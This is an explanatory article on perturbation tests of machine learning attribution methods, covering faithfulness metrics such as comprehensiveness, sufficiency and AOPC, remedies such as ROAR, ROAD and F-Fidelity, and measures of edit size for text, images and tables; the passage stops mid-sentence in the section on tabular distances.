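# Edit size in perturbation tests of attribution methods

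## What a perturbation test of an explanation does

A perturbation test checks an explanation of a machine learning model's prediction. The tester alters the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important, runs the model again, and records how far the prediction moves. If those parts mattered to the model, its confidence should fall or its answer should change. Researchers were running these tests on image classifiers by 2015 and now run them on large language models. The result depends on both the explanation and how much of the input the tester altered, and it is easy to overlook the amount altered when comparing two explanations by their scores.

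### Attribution, faithfulness and plausibility

The explanations under test come from attribution methods, which take a trained model and a single input and score each part of that input (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) for its importance to the prediction. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write this as a function that maps an input with d features to a list of d importance scores. They explain that there are so many methods because the d unknown scores have to be derived from only one prediction. Infinitely many lists would fit, so each method needs extra assumptions to choose one.

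In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) sort attribution methods into four families. Perturbation-based methods mask a word and observe how the output changes. Gradient-based methods compute how fast the output changes with small changes to the input. Surrogate methods fit a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near the input. Decomposition methods split the output into contributions that add up to it.

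In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) gave the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" to a neural network trained to label film-review sentences as positive or negative. They then applied four attribution methods to the same model and sentence, and got four different sets of scores for the nine words.

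Most readers would expect "amazingly" and "well" to rank highest. An explanation that highlights them is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing. It is faithful only if the model relied on those words. If the model had accidentally learned from its training data to treat "cop" as a sign of a good review, a faithful explanation would rank "cop" first, even if people found that unconvincing.

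Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers must keep plausibility and faithfulness apart. They describe a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge would be trusting reasons the model never used. They also argue that human opinion should not be part of a test of faithfulness, because a person who could see whether the explanation was right would not need it. They want faithfulness measured by degree, since no explanation short of the model itself will match the model everywhere. A perturbation test suits these demands fairly well, because it needs only the model's own outputs and gives a number.

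### The steps of a test

In the cop-story review, now with invented numbers, the model gives the positive class a probability of 0.96, and an attribution method ranks "amazingly" first, "well" second and "understands" third. The tester chooses a number k, deletes the k top-ranked words and runs the model on what is left.

| Words deleted (k) | What the model reads | Probability of "positive" | Drop | Flip |
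|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well | 0.96 | 0 | no |
| 1 | A cop story that understands the medium well | 0.90 | 0.06 | no |
| 2 | A cop story that understands the medium | 0.58 | 0.38 | no |
| 3 | A cop story that the medium | 0.41 | 0.55 | yes |

The tester can record the drop in confidence and whether the prediction flips, meaning that the predicted class changes. With two classes, a flip happens when the probability passes 0.5. The flip rate is the share of reviews in a set on which the prediction changes. A flip is easy to understand and matches what users see, but it ignores the size of the drop. A fall from 0.52 to 0.49 counts as a flip, but a much larger fall from 0.96 to 0.51 does not.

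Two flip measures have become standard in work on text. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) reports how often removing the top-ranked word flips the prediction, and the average fraction of words the tester must remove to flip it. In the invented case, the first measure is 0 and the second is three ninths. The second is a measure of edit size, the distance between the original input and the altered one, counted here in words.

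### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC

The common measures of confidence loss come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. Write p(x) for the probability that the model gives to the class it predicts for the full input x, and R for the top-ranked words. The class stays fixed when the input changes. Then:

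comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

An explanation does well if comprehensiveness is high, meaning the model lost confidence when the top-ranked words were removed, and sufficiency is low, meaning those words were nearly enough by themselves. With k = 2 in the table, comprehensiveness is 0.38. If the model's probability were 0.93 with only "amazingly well" as input, sufficiency would be 0.03. Either measure is negative when the altered input makes the model more confident than the original did.

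Published sufficiency scores are easy to misread because whether higher or lower is better depends on how sufficiency is defined. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) checks whether the prediction flips instead of comparing probabilities. It scores sufficiency as 1 when the prediction stays the same on the kept words alone, so higher is better.

DeYoung and colleagues' results show that a more plausible explanation can be less faithful. They compared two methods on film reviews. One used attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that govern how much each word draws on the others. The other was LIME, a surrogate method that fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. The attention weights agreed better with the human markings (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect), but removing LIME's top words reduced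 the model's confidence more, with a comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.129.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also disagree with each other. Suppose a review contains two words of praise, either of which is enough for a positive prediction. Highlighting only one scores very well on sufficiency but very badly on comprehensiveness, because the other word is still enough for the prediction when the first is removed. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They trace this to an ambiguity in the explanations themselves, since highlighting doesn't show whether the prediction depends on the highlighted words or whether those words suffice for it. Flip measures add to the disagreement. On the cop-story review, Chan and colleagues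 found that the fraction of words needed for a flip put LIME first of the four methods and word omission last, while sufficiency gave exactly the reverse. Among their six measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency were better than the flip measures at distinguishing real attributions from random scores.

All of these numbers depend on k. DeYoung and colleagues first set k to the average length of the human markings in each dataset. Their second solution was to average over several values of k, an idea from Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. Samek and colleagues worked with images. They ranked small squares of 9 by 9 pixels by importance, overwrote the top one with random pixel values, then the second as well, and so on for 100 steps, by which point they had replaced 15.7% of the picture. The average drop along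 the way is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × the sum, for k = 0 to L, of [p(x) − p(x without the top k parts)]

Here L is the number of steps, and the tester averages the result over all inputs. A good ranking makes confidence fall early, which raises the area. Samek and colleagues included a random order of squares as a reference. A gradient-based method did worse than this random order on one of their three image collections.

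For text, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words. Practice has changed little since. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which tests language models with some attention layers removed, uses the top 10 to 50% in steps of ten. In short texts, different percentages can select the same number of words. If the tester rounds up, 1, 5 and 10% of a nine-word review are all one word. Papers also differ in how they calculate the average. The four rows of the table give an AOPC of about 0.25, but *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the step at which nothing has changed, which raises the average to 0.33.

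Edin and colleagues also show that AOPC is unreliable for comparing models. They take two models that each compute a weighted sum of four features. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. The true importance of each feature is known in models this simple, so both explanations can be exactly right. Removing features in order of importance, starting with the most important, gives cumulative drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 in the first model, an average of 0.75. In the second, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second explanation scores higher only because its model relies on fewer features. Comparisons between attribution methods should therefore use the same model.

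### What takes the place of an altered word

The table used deletion, but the tester could have done something else with "amazingly". The rule for what replaces an altered part is the replacement operator. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compare five for text, the first five below:

- Deletion takes the word out and closes the gap, so the text gets shorter.
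- A mask token puts a placeholder where the word stood. Some testers use the model's symbol for an unknown word instead.
- A zero vector leaves the position in place but sets the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, to zeros.
- An attention mask leaves the text alone and stops the rest of the network from drawing on that word.
- Marginalising fills the gap with many candidate words from a language model and combines the predictions, giving more weight to the likelier candidates.
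- An editor model, the choice of Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, is a separate language model that fills the masked positions with new words meant to change the prediction.

*When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) describes one soft version of the test, which blanks out a random fraction of each word's embedding, with the fraction set by the word's importance score. Image tests usually replace pixels with random values or a fixed colour, or blur them.

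Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, cite earlier findings that attribution methods receive very different scores when pixels are set to zero than when they are filled with noise. They also stop after masking 15% of the pixels, because heavier masking produces out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the model's training data.

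### Equal flip rates, unequal edits

Suppose a researcher compares two attribution methods, A and B, on a hundred reviews of ten words each. Edits guided by each method flip 80 of the predictions, so the methods have the same flip rate. But the edits guided by A change two words in each review, while those guided by B change six.

Equal flip rates can be unequal evidence when methods edit different numbers of words. Methods A and B each flip 80% of predictions, but A edits two of a review's ten words and B edits six. If each review has one decisive word, and the prediction flips exactly when an edit alters it, editing two words at random would flip 20% of predictions and editing six would flip 60%. A's flip rate is then four times the chance rate, while B's is a third higher than chance. If each review instead has two decisive words and altering either is enough, random edits to two words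 would flip about 38% of predictions and random edits to six about 87%, so B does worse than chance.

A tester can avoid this mismatch by fixing k in advance and altering exactly k words for every method. The mismatch arises when the method influences how much text is altered. Some methods highlight whole phrases and others single words, so the top three items from each cover different amounts of text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* avoids this by altering the same number of tokens (words or pieces of words) for every type of explanation. The cause is harder to see with soft operators. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show that methods with higher average attribution scores keep more words and can do better on the test for that reason alone.

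Edit size depends on both how many parts are altered and how far each part moves. Replacing "amazingly" with "very" and replacing it with "terribly" both alter one word in nine, but the second edit takes the review much further from the original. In tests on images, Samek and colleagues overwrote at most 15.7% of the picture with values unrelated to the original pixels. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a new gradient-based attribution method, includes a test that changes the whole image slightly by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, then compares the change in output predicted from the attribution with the change that occurs. An edit budget, the largest edit size a test allows, may be set at 20% of the words, which limits how many parts change but not how far each one moves. Which of the two to limit, or how to combine them, depends on the choice of distance measure.

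Running or judging a perturbation test requires knowing why large edits change predictions regardless of the explanation, how to measure an edit, how to keep its size equal across methods, and how to find the smallest edit that flips the prediction. It then requires knowing how to count the words a language model must rewrite, how to weigh small edits against informative flips, and how to use the flips to compare methods while making the limits of the comparison clear.

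## Why large edits change predictions whatever the explanation says

A large edit can change a prediction by removing most of the evidence for it, or by producing an input so unlike the training data that the model's output on it means little. If the tester also retrains the model on altered inputs, the model can learn to predict the label from the outline of the removed region. These effects can occur whether the explanation is perfect, poor or a random list of scores.

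### Running out of evidence

Suppose a classifier scores a ten-word review by adding 0.2 for each word and subtracting a fixed 0.9, and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. The full review scores 10 × 0.2 − 0.9 = 1.1. If the tester deletes any five words, the score falls to 5 × 0.2 − 0.9 = 0.1, which is still positive. If the tester deletes any six, it falls to 4 × 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.1, and the prediction flips. Since it doesn't matter which words are deleted, every attribution method has a flip rate of 0% at five words and 100% at six.

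This classifier is working correctly. It predicts "positive" only when at least five of these words are present, and the tester left four. The flip shows that the six deleted words mattered together, but not that they were a better choice than any other six.

Real inputs are usually less even. Suppose instead that two strong words add 0.5 each and the other eight add 0.125 each, so the full review still scores 1.1. A correct attribution method ranks the two strong words first. The table gives the chance of a flip in both reviews.

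| Words deleted | Ten equal words, any choice | Two strong words, correct ranking | Two strong words, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 7% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 13% |
| 5 | 0% | 100% | 22% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a limit of three deleted words, choosing them by the correct ranking flips the prediction 93 percentage points more often than choosing them at random. With a limit of six, the gap is only 13 points, because deleting one strong word and any five weak ones is enough to flip the prediction. Deleting two words never flips it, so a limit of two isn't useful either.

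### Inputs unlike the training data

In the ten-word classifier, a missing word adds nothing, but most neural networks have no such rule. A review with half its words replaced by mask tokens is out of distribution for a model that never saw mask tokens while learning to classify reviews, so the model's prediction may change for reasons unrelated to the removed words.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe an image classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, the prediction flips to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. They call this systematic distortion missingness bias, and they measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on intact inputs and on inputs with random parts removed. In their experience, its severity correlates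 strongly with the share of the input removed.

The errors in the brain scans were also biased towards "healthy", even when the researchers avoided the central areas most likely to contain a tumour. In a flip test on such a model, scans with tumours would flip easily while healthy scans would hardly flip at all, so the flip rate would depend partly on the mix of scans in the test set.

Hase and colleagues separated the effect of strange inputs from the effect of lost words. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on film-review sentiment and on SNLI, a dataset for classifying how the meanings of two sentences relate, using ten random seeds, the numbers that fix a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. They then removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random, with each of five replacement operators, and recorded how far accuracy fell.

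Every operator removed the same positions, so any difference in accuracy had to come from what replaced the words. Mask tokens and attention masks lowered accuracy the least. For BERT on film reviews, zero vectors lowered it by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did. Marginalising was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best operator, which is surprising because text with plausible words in the gaps ought to look more natural than text full of placeholders. One possible reason is that the new words add evidence of their own.

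Hase and colleagues then tried what they call counterfactual training, which pairs each training example with a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens. On SNLI, this made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on text with missing tokens and nearly eliminated the gaps between operators. Accuracy on intact text fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. The retrained models were far more accurate with the same amount of text missing, so much of the damage from large edits had come from the inputs being unfamiliar.

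Training the model on fragments also changed faithfulness scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the comprehensiveness of explanations found by random search fell from 55.78 to 31.62, where 100 is a complete loss of confidence. The score fell on every dataset, but most on BoolQ. Some of the fall may reflect a real change in the model, because training on fragments could teach it to rely on more of the words, so that removing a few matters less. Even so, the original score did not measure the explanation alone.

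Random search tries random sets of tokens and keeps the set that scores best on the test. With each method limited to roughly 1,000 runs of the model per explanation, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. Sufficiency involves very large edits, removing 50 to 95% of the text. On comprehensiveness, which removes 5 to 50%, LIME won 7 of 10 comparisons.

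Hase and colleagues argue that unfamiliar inputs make good scores easier to find, because more subsets of words push the model's confidence to one extreme or the other. That can't be the whole reason random search does well, since it also won four of the five sufficiency comparisons on models with counterfactual training. It also has the advantage of optimising the test score directly, which LIME does not.

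We don't know which features a trained model really uses, so these experiments can't show which test scores are right. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set a network's weights by hand so that it counts pixels of certain colours and outputs the most common colour. They therefore knew which pixels mattered. They ranked attribution methods by how well each one found those pixels, then ranked them again with three perturbation tests.

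They did this for two versions of the network, one that ignores colours outside its set and one in which those colours disturb the count. The second version imitates the erratic behaviour of trained networks on new kinds of input. The table shows how well each test's ranking matched the true one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Perturbation test | Unfamiliar colours ignored | Unfamiliar colours disturb the count |
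|---|---|---|
| Insertion: start from a blank image and restore the top-ranked pixels | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion: remove the top-ranked pixels | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N: remove random sets of pixels and compare the effect with their summed scores | 0.81 | 0.65 |

All three tests got worse, and Insertion, which starts by altering the entire image, became useless. But none was perfect even when unfamiliar colours had no effect, so perturbation tests have other faults. The drop may differ in size in trained networks, because Zhang and colleagues built in the disturbance themselves.

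### Is there any ambiguity in a single model?

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarizes the usual complaint about these inputs, which is that a prediction may drop because the altered input is strange, and the drop then fails to measure importance. Hase and colleagues point out a weakness in this complaint. For a single trained model, the prediction certainly changed because the tester replaced some words. A model trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would have been a different model.

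They still think the scores are misleading, because readers expect an importance score to reflect how the model learned to treat words as evidence, not the random seed or technical settings chosen by the designer. Yet where the model has no data to learn from, the seed and those settings largely determine its output.

Hase and colleagues give the example of a BERT model trained to label single words as positive or negative. To test how important a word is, the tester replaces it with a mask token. Every word then becomes the same input, a lone mask token, which did not appear in this training. If the model happens to label that input "negative", the prediction flips for every word it labels positive and stays the same for the rest. With another seed, the reverse could happen. Hase and colleagues describe such explanations as socially misaligned, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations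 that convey something other than what people expect.

Which side is right depends on what the tester wants to know. A company that plans to run a classifier on redacted documents should measure flips on redacted documents. But a claim about faithfulness concerns what the model relied on in the original input, and for that purpose Hase and colleagues have the better argument. A tester who can train the model could check for the problem by repeating the test on copies trained with different seeds. Large differences between the copies would suggest the problem but not prove it, because seeds also affect how a model handles ordinary inputs.

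### Retraining and the shape of the gap

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the best-known remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester removes the top-ranked share of pixels from every image in a dataset, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The new model sees the gaps throughout training, so they are no longer unfamiliar. The attribution method scores well if accuracy falls much further than it does after random removal.

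Retraining worked as intended on artificial data. When the researchers removed the uninformative features first, the retrained model lost no accuracy until they had removed 75% of the features and started on the informative ones. Redundant features are harder to handle, since accuracy may not fall until every copy of the same information is removed.

ROAR requires a lot of computation. The original study trained five models for each attribution method at each level of removal. ROAR also gives a single result for a whole dataset, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, notes that retraining does not directly assess the explanation of a specific input.

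Retraining also lets information leak through the shape of the removed region. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, illustrate this with a model that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method marks the object, so the tester blanks it out, leaving a patch on the left in some images and on the right in others. The retrained model can learn to predict the side from the position of the patch. Its accuracy then stays high, so the good attribution method gets a bad score.

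In practice, the outlines of the removed regions can reveal a lot about an image's class. Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify small photographs from CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, using only these outlines. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with the outlines from one attribution method, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

They solve this by making the gaps hard to see, replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. To check the result, they ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The two rankings were unrelated when the gaps were filled with a single colour (correlation −0.01), but the correlation rose to 0.61 with the blended filling.

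The blended filling also made retraining almost unnecessary. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 for one removal order and from 0.09 to 0.94 for the other. Rong and colleagues call the version without retraining ROAD, for "remove and debias". Testing one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

Two rankings can agree and both be wrong if they share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent bias linked to the blurriness of attribution maps. ROAD's filling is also specific to images, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, while there is no obvious way to average the words on either side of a gap.

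In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) found another leak in ROAR. They tested three gradient-based attribution methods on three image datasets, removing 90% of each image. Under ROAR, all three methods looked worse than random removal.

They trace this to negative scores, which mark features that count against the predicted class. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so these features stay in the image. Suppose wheels are visible in 40 of 100 photographs of cars and 80 of 100 photographs of lorries. Wheels are then better evidence for "lorry" than for "car", so they can get positive scores in the lorry photographs and negative scores in the car photographs. ROAR removes them from the lorries and leaves them on the cars. Before the edit, a third of the photographs with visible wheels showed cars. Afterwards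 all of them do, so the retrained model can use visible wheels to recognise cars.

Cai and colleagues suggest keeping the top-ranked parts and removing the rest. They fine-tune the existing model, training it a little further, instead of retraining from scratch. The version that needs the least compute adjusts only the final layer, which is about 100 times faster than full retraining and leaves the rest of the explained model unchanged.

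In their small-scale tests of this approach, the best method was Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. They count this in favour of the approach because theory predicts that it would be the best of the three. The argument is partly circular, since it assumes the quality of a method the test is supposed to judge. On a larger image model, Swin Transformer, Integrated Gradients did barely better than random.

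*Local Additive Feature Attribution* still calls ROAR one of the more defensible criteria because it explicitly controls for the change in the data. Training on the gaps makes them familiar to the model, but it also lets the model learn from the information they leak, which weakens this argument for ROAR.

### Adapting the model to random gaps

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, avoid the leak by fine-tuning a copy of the model without using the explanation. They train it on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fixed share of the input. One fine-tuned copy is enough for every attribution method. In the test, they remove a random selection of the top-ranked parts, up to the same share. For example, if the limit is 10% and the explanation highlights 40 words of a 100-word text, a tester who planned to remove half of the highlighted words could remove only 10 instead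 of 20.

To check the test, Zheng and colleagues took established attribution methods and added increasing amounts of noise to their scores. The test should rank the versions from least to most noisy. The table shows how well four tests recovered this order for an image classifier when the most important parts of the image were removed. A score of −1 means the order was perfect, and +1 means it was exactly reversed.

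| Test | SmoothGrad Squared | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Removing all top-ranked parts | −0.68 | 0.81 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 |
| Removing a random selection of top-ranked parts, without fine-tuning | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 |

For GradCAM, an attribution method that produces coarse heat maps, ROAR ranked the versions in almost exactly the reverse order. Removing fewer parts helped a good deal, and fine-tuning with the limit on removal helped further. On film-review sentences, the plain test already scored a perfect −1.00, so F-Fidelity could not improve on it. The check is also fairly easy because the noise rose in steps of 20%. A test that can distinguish such versions may still fail to separate two methods of similar quality.

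Sridhar and colleagues' method, MCal, applies a linear adjustment to the class scores without changing the model. They fit the adjustment so that the prediction for a damaged input matches the model's original prediction for the intact one, and they recommend a separate adjustment for each share of the input removed. In medical images, text and tables, MCal often reduced missingness bias more than fine-tuning on damaged inputs did, although fine-tuning worked better for the brain scans.

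MCal takes little compute, but it needs the model's class scores, which some commercial language models do not provide. It also pushes predictions back towards the original class even if the edit removed the decisive evidence, so it may hide some of the real loss that a perturbation test is meant to detect.

### Training-supported edits

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define an attribution as faithful only with respect to a stated set of edits. Its scores must predict the effects of those edits to within a stated tolerance. The edits must also be training-supported, meaning that the model's training included inputs edited this way or explicitly prepared the model for them. If a model never saw masked text in training, masking its input can't establish that an explanation is faithful.

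The team, from the company Guide Labs, trained a language model, Steerling-8B, that meets this condition for masking. It learned to fill in masked tokens in texts where anywhere from none to all of the tokens were masked. This training made the mask token a familiar sign that a position holds no information, so the team can score a token's importance by masking it.

Most language models learn by predicting the next token, without masks in their training data. To meet the definition, their developers would have to train them further or retrain them from scratch. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison doesn't isolate masking's effect on performance, because the model was also trained to express its predictions through thousands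 of human-readable concepts.

Training on random masks may not fully prepare a model for a perturbation test. A random mask over 20% of a text rarely covers exactly the most important 20% of the words, so even a model trained on many masked texts could have seen very few like the ones in the test.

### Which model the test is about

Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) object in *EvalAttAI* that retraining replaces one error with another, because the tester then judges the explanation on a model with different parameters. This objection applies more to some remedies than to others.

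| Remedy | Does the test use the explained model? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | No, it uses new models | Many rounds of training, and information leaks |
| ROAD | Yes | Works only where neighbouring parts are alike |
| Fine-tuning the final layer | Partly, as the other layers stay the same | Needs explanations for many training examples |
| F-Fidelity | No, it uses a fine-tuned copy | One round of fine-tuning, and a limit on how much the tester can remove |
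| MCal | Yes, with adjusted outputs | May hide a real loss of evidence |
| Counterfactual training | Yes, if people use the adapted model | A small loss of accuracy |
| Masking from the start of training | Yes | Requires a new model |

Counterfactual training answers the objection only if the adapted model is the one in use. If a bank trains an adapted copy for an audit but keeps the original in service, the audit tests explanations of the copy rather than of the model the bank uses.

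A copy can be about as accurate as the original and still work differently. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on artificial images in which objects at the centre and at the edge both indicated the right answer. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. Another network could do equally well using the centre, and an explanation faithful to one would be wrong about the other.

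Nielsen and colleagues keep the original model and avoid gaps by adding a faint copy of the attribution map to the image. They then measure how far accuracy falls. Such small changes leave nearly all the evidence in place and keep the image close to the original. But they test how sensitive the model is to slight changes, and Madsen and colleagues point out that people usually want to know what would happen if a feature were missing or substantially different. The two effects can differ when the model's response is far from linear.

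Testers still need to control edit size after adapting the model. The ten-word classifier handles missing words correctly and has no leaks, yet deleting any six words flips its prediction. F-Fidelity is the only remedy in the table with a built-in limit on how much the tester removes.

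## Measuring how far an edited input is from the original

Different measures of edit size can rank the same two edits in opposite orders, so an edit budget is hard to interpret unless the tester states which measure was used.

### Counting changed words

The simplest measure for text is the share of tokens altered:

share altered = original tokens replaced or deleted ÷ tokens in the original

Replacing "amazingly" in the nine-word cop-story review changes 1/9 of its words, or 0.11. This fraction is a convenient budget, but it leaves out insertions. Adding "Not" at the start of the review reverses its meaning without changing any of the nine original words. Comparing the two texts position by position overcounts the insertion, because the new word shifts all the others by one place and every word seems to have changed.

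Normalised edit distance avoids both problems. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. Adding "Not" to the review gives 1/10, or 0.10.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) gives two positive rewrites of the 11-word sentence "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience". One is "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", which takes four replacements and three deletions, for a distance of 7/11, or 0.64. The other keeps the ending and says that the film "managed to engage the audience". It takes three replacements, for a distance of 3/11, or 0.27. Both rewrites make the review positive, but the first edit is more than twice as large as the second.

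The distance also depends on the unit used to count edits. Counted in characters, "illegal" is two deletions from "legal" but six edits from "illegitimate", so the antonym is closer than the synonym. Counted in words, moving a two-word phrase can take four edits, two deletions and two insertions, even if the meaning stays the same.

### One sentence, several sizes

*Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (Chiang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) edits each of 1,000 Reddit sentences in six ways, changing at most one content word each time. The first four rows of the table are its edits of "And that is why it is (or was) illegal." The last row is an invented paraphrase.

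| Edited sentence | Original words altered | Normalised edit distance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| And that is why it is (or was) illegitimate. | 1 of 9 | 0.11 | Nearly the same |
| And that is why it is (or was) legal. | 1 of 9 | 0.11 | Reversed |
| And that is why it is (or was) illiegal. | 1 of 9 | 0.11 | The same, with a typo |
| And that is why it is (or was) not illegal. | 0 of 9 | 0.10 | Reversed |
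| Which explains why this is (or was) unlawful. | 5 of 9 | 0.56 | Nearly the same |

The paraphrase has more than five times the edit distance of the negation, although only the negation changes what the sentence claims. Limiting edits to 20% of the words would allow the negation but rule out the paraphrase.

### Embedding distance

Embedding distance is an attempt to measure meaning directly. A separate model, called a sentence encoder, turns each text into an embedding, here a list of numbers for the whole text. Texts with similar meanings should get embeddings that point in similar directions. For embeddings u and v:

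embedding distance = 1 − (u · v) ÷ (length of u × length of v)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way. For the made-up embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96, so the distance is 0.04.

This measure often misses negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about funding for Fulbright scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the two sentences gave 0.98, so the contradiction counted as the smaller edit. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces the problem to the usual definition of semantic similarity, which is based mainly on topic, and a sentence and its negation have the same topic.

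*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) finds that in a model that matches text with images, putting "not" before a phrase moves the phrase's embedding by 31% of its length. But if the length stays the same, the original and edited embeddings still have a cosine similarity of 0.95.

The choice of encoder can reverse the result. Chiang and colleagues compared 60 encoders on their edited sentences. Encoders trained on paraphrase data were extremely sensitive to negation, probably because that data included contradictory sentence pairs. Another group, trained on 1.17 billion sentence pairs of many kinds, mostly rated a negated sentence as closer to the original than a sentence with a word replaced by a synonym. Only 0.24% of those pairs came from datasets that mark contradictions.

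Kalyvas and colleagues' results show that edit distance and embedding distance can differ widely across a whole dataset. They asked language models to edit texts so that the models' own predictions would change. With plain instructions, the edits by Qwen-2.5 32B had an average normalised edit distance of 0.26 on film reviews and 0.27 on sentence pairs from SNLI, but the embedding distances were 0.06 and 0.30. A film review with its sentiment reversed is still about the same film, whereas the SNLI edits often changed who was doing what. The model's prediction flipped in more than 90% of cases on both datasets, so an edit can change the decisive evidence even when the embedding distance is small.

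### Distances between images

An image is a list of pixel values, so a tester can subtract the original from the edited version and measure the differences d₁, d₂ and so on. There are three common ways to combine them:

L1 = |d₁| + |d₂| + …

L2 = √(d₁² + d₂² + …)

L-infinity = the largest |dᵢ|

Suppose an image has four pixels with values from 0 to 1. One edit changes a single pixel by 0.9, and another changes each of the four by 0.3.

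| Measure | One pixel by 0.9 | Four pixels by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pixels altered | 25% | 100% |
| L1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| L2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| L-infinity | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The edit to all four pixels is larger by the first two measures and smaller by the last two. L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes, L2 gives extra weight to large changes, and L-infinity is the size of the largest change. A limit on L-infinity therefore allows every pixel to change, but only slightly.

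None of these measures reflects what the pixels show. Shifting a picture of thin black and white stripes sideways by one stripe changes every pixel as much as possible, but a viewer sees almost the same picture. Erasing a small tumour from a scan changes very few pixels. L1 and L2 also grow with the size of the image, so comparing images of different sizes requires dividing L1 by the number of pixels and L2 by the square root of that number.

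### Distances between rows of a table

Columns in a table have different units, so adding up raw differences makes little sense. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict whether houses cost more than $1.5 million. Their table contains every combination of the allowed values in four columns: area from 500 to 10,000 square feet, one to five bedrooms, one to four bathrooms and one to four floors.

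They measure edits with Gower's distance, which divides the change in each column by that column's range and averages over the p columns:

Gower's distance = (1/p) × the sum over columns of |change| ÷ (maximum − minimum)

For a column of categories, the change counts as 0 if the value stays the same and 1 if it differs. Among the alternatives they tried is an L1 distance that divides each change by the column's median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of its values from their median:

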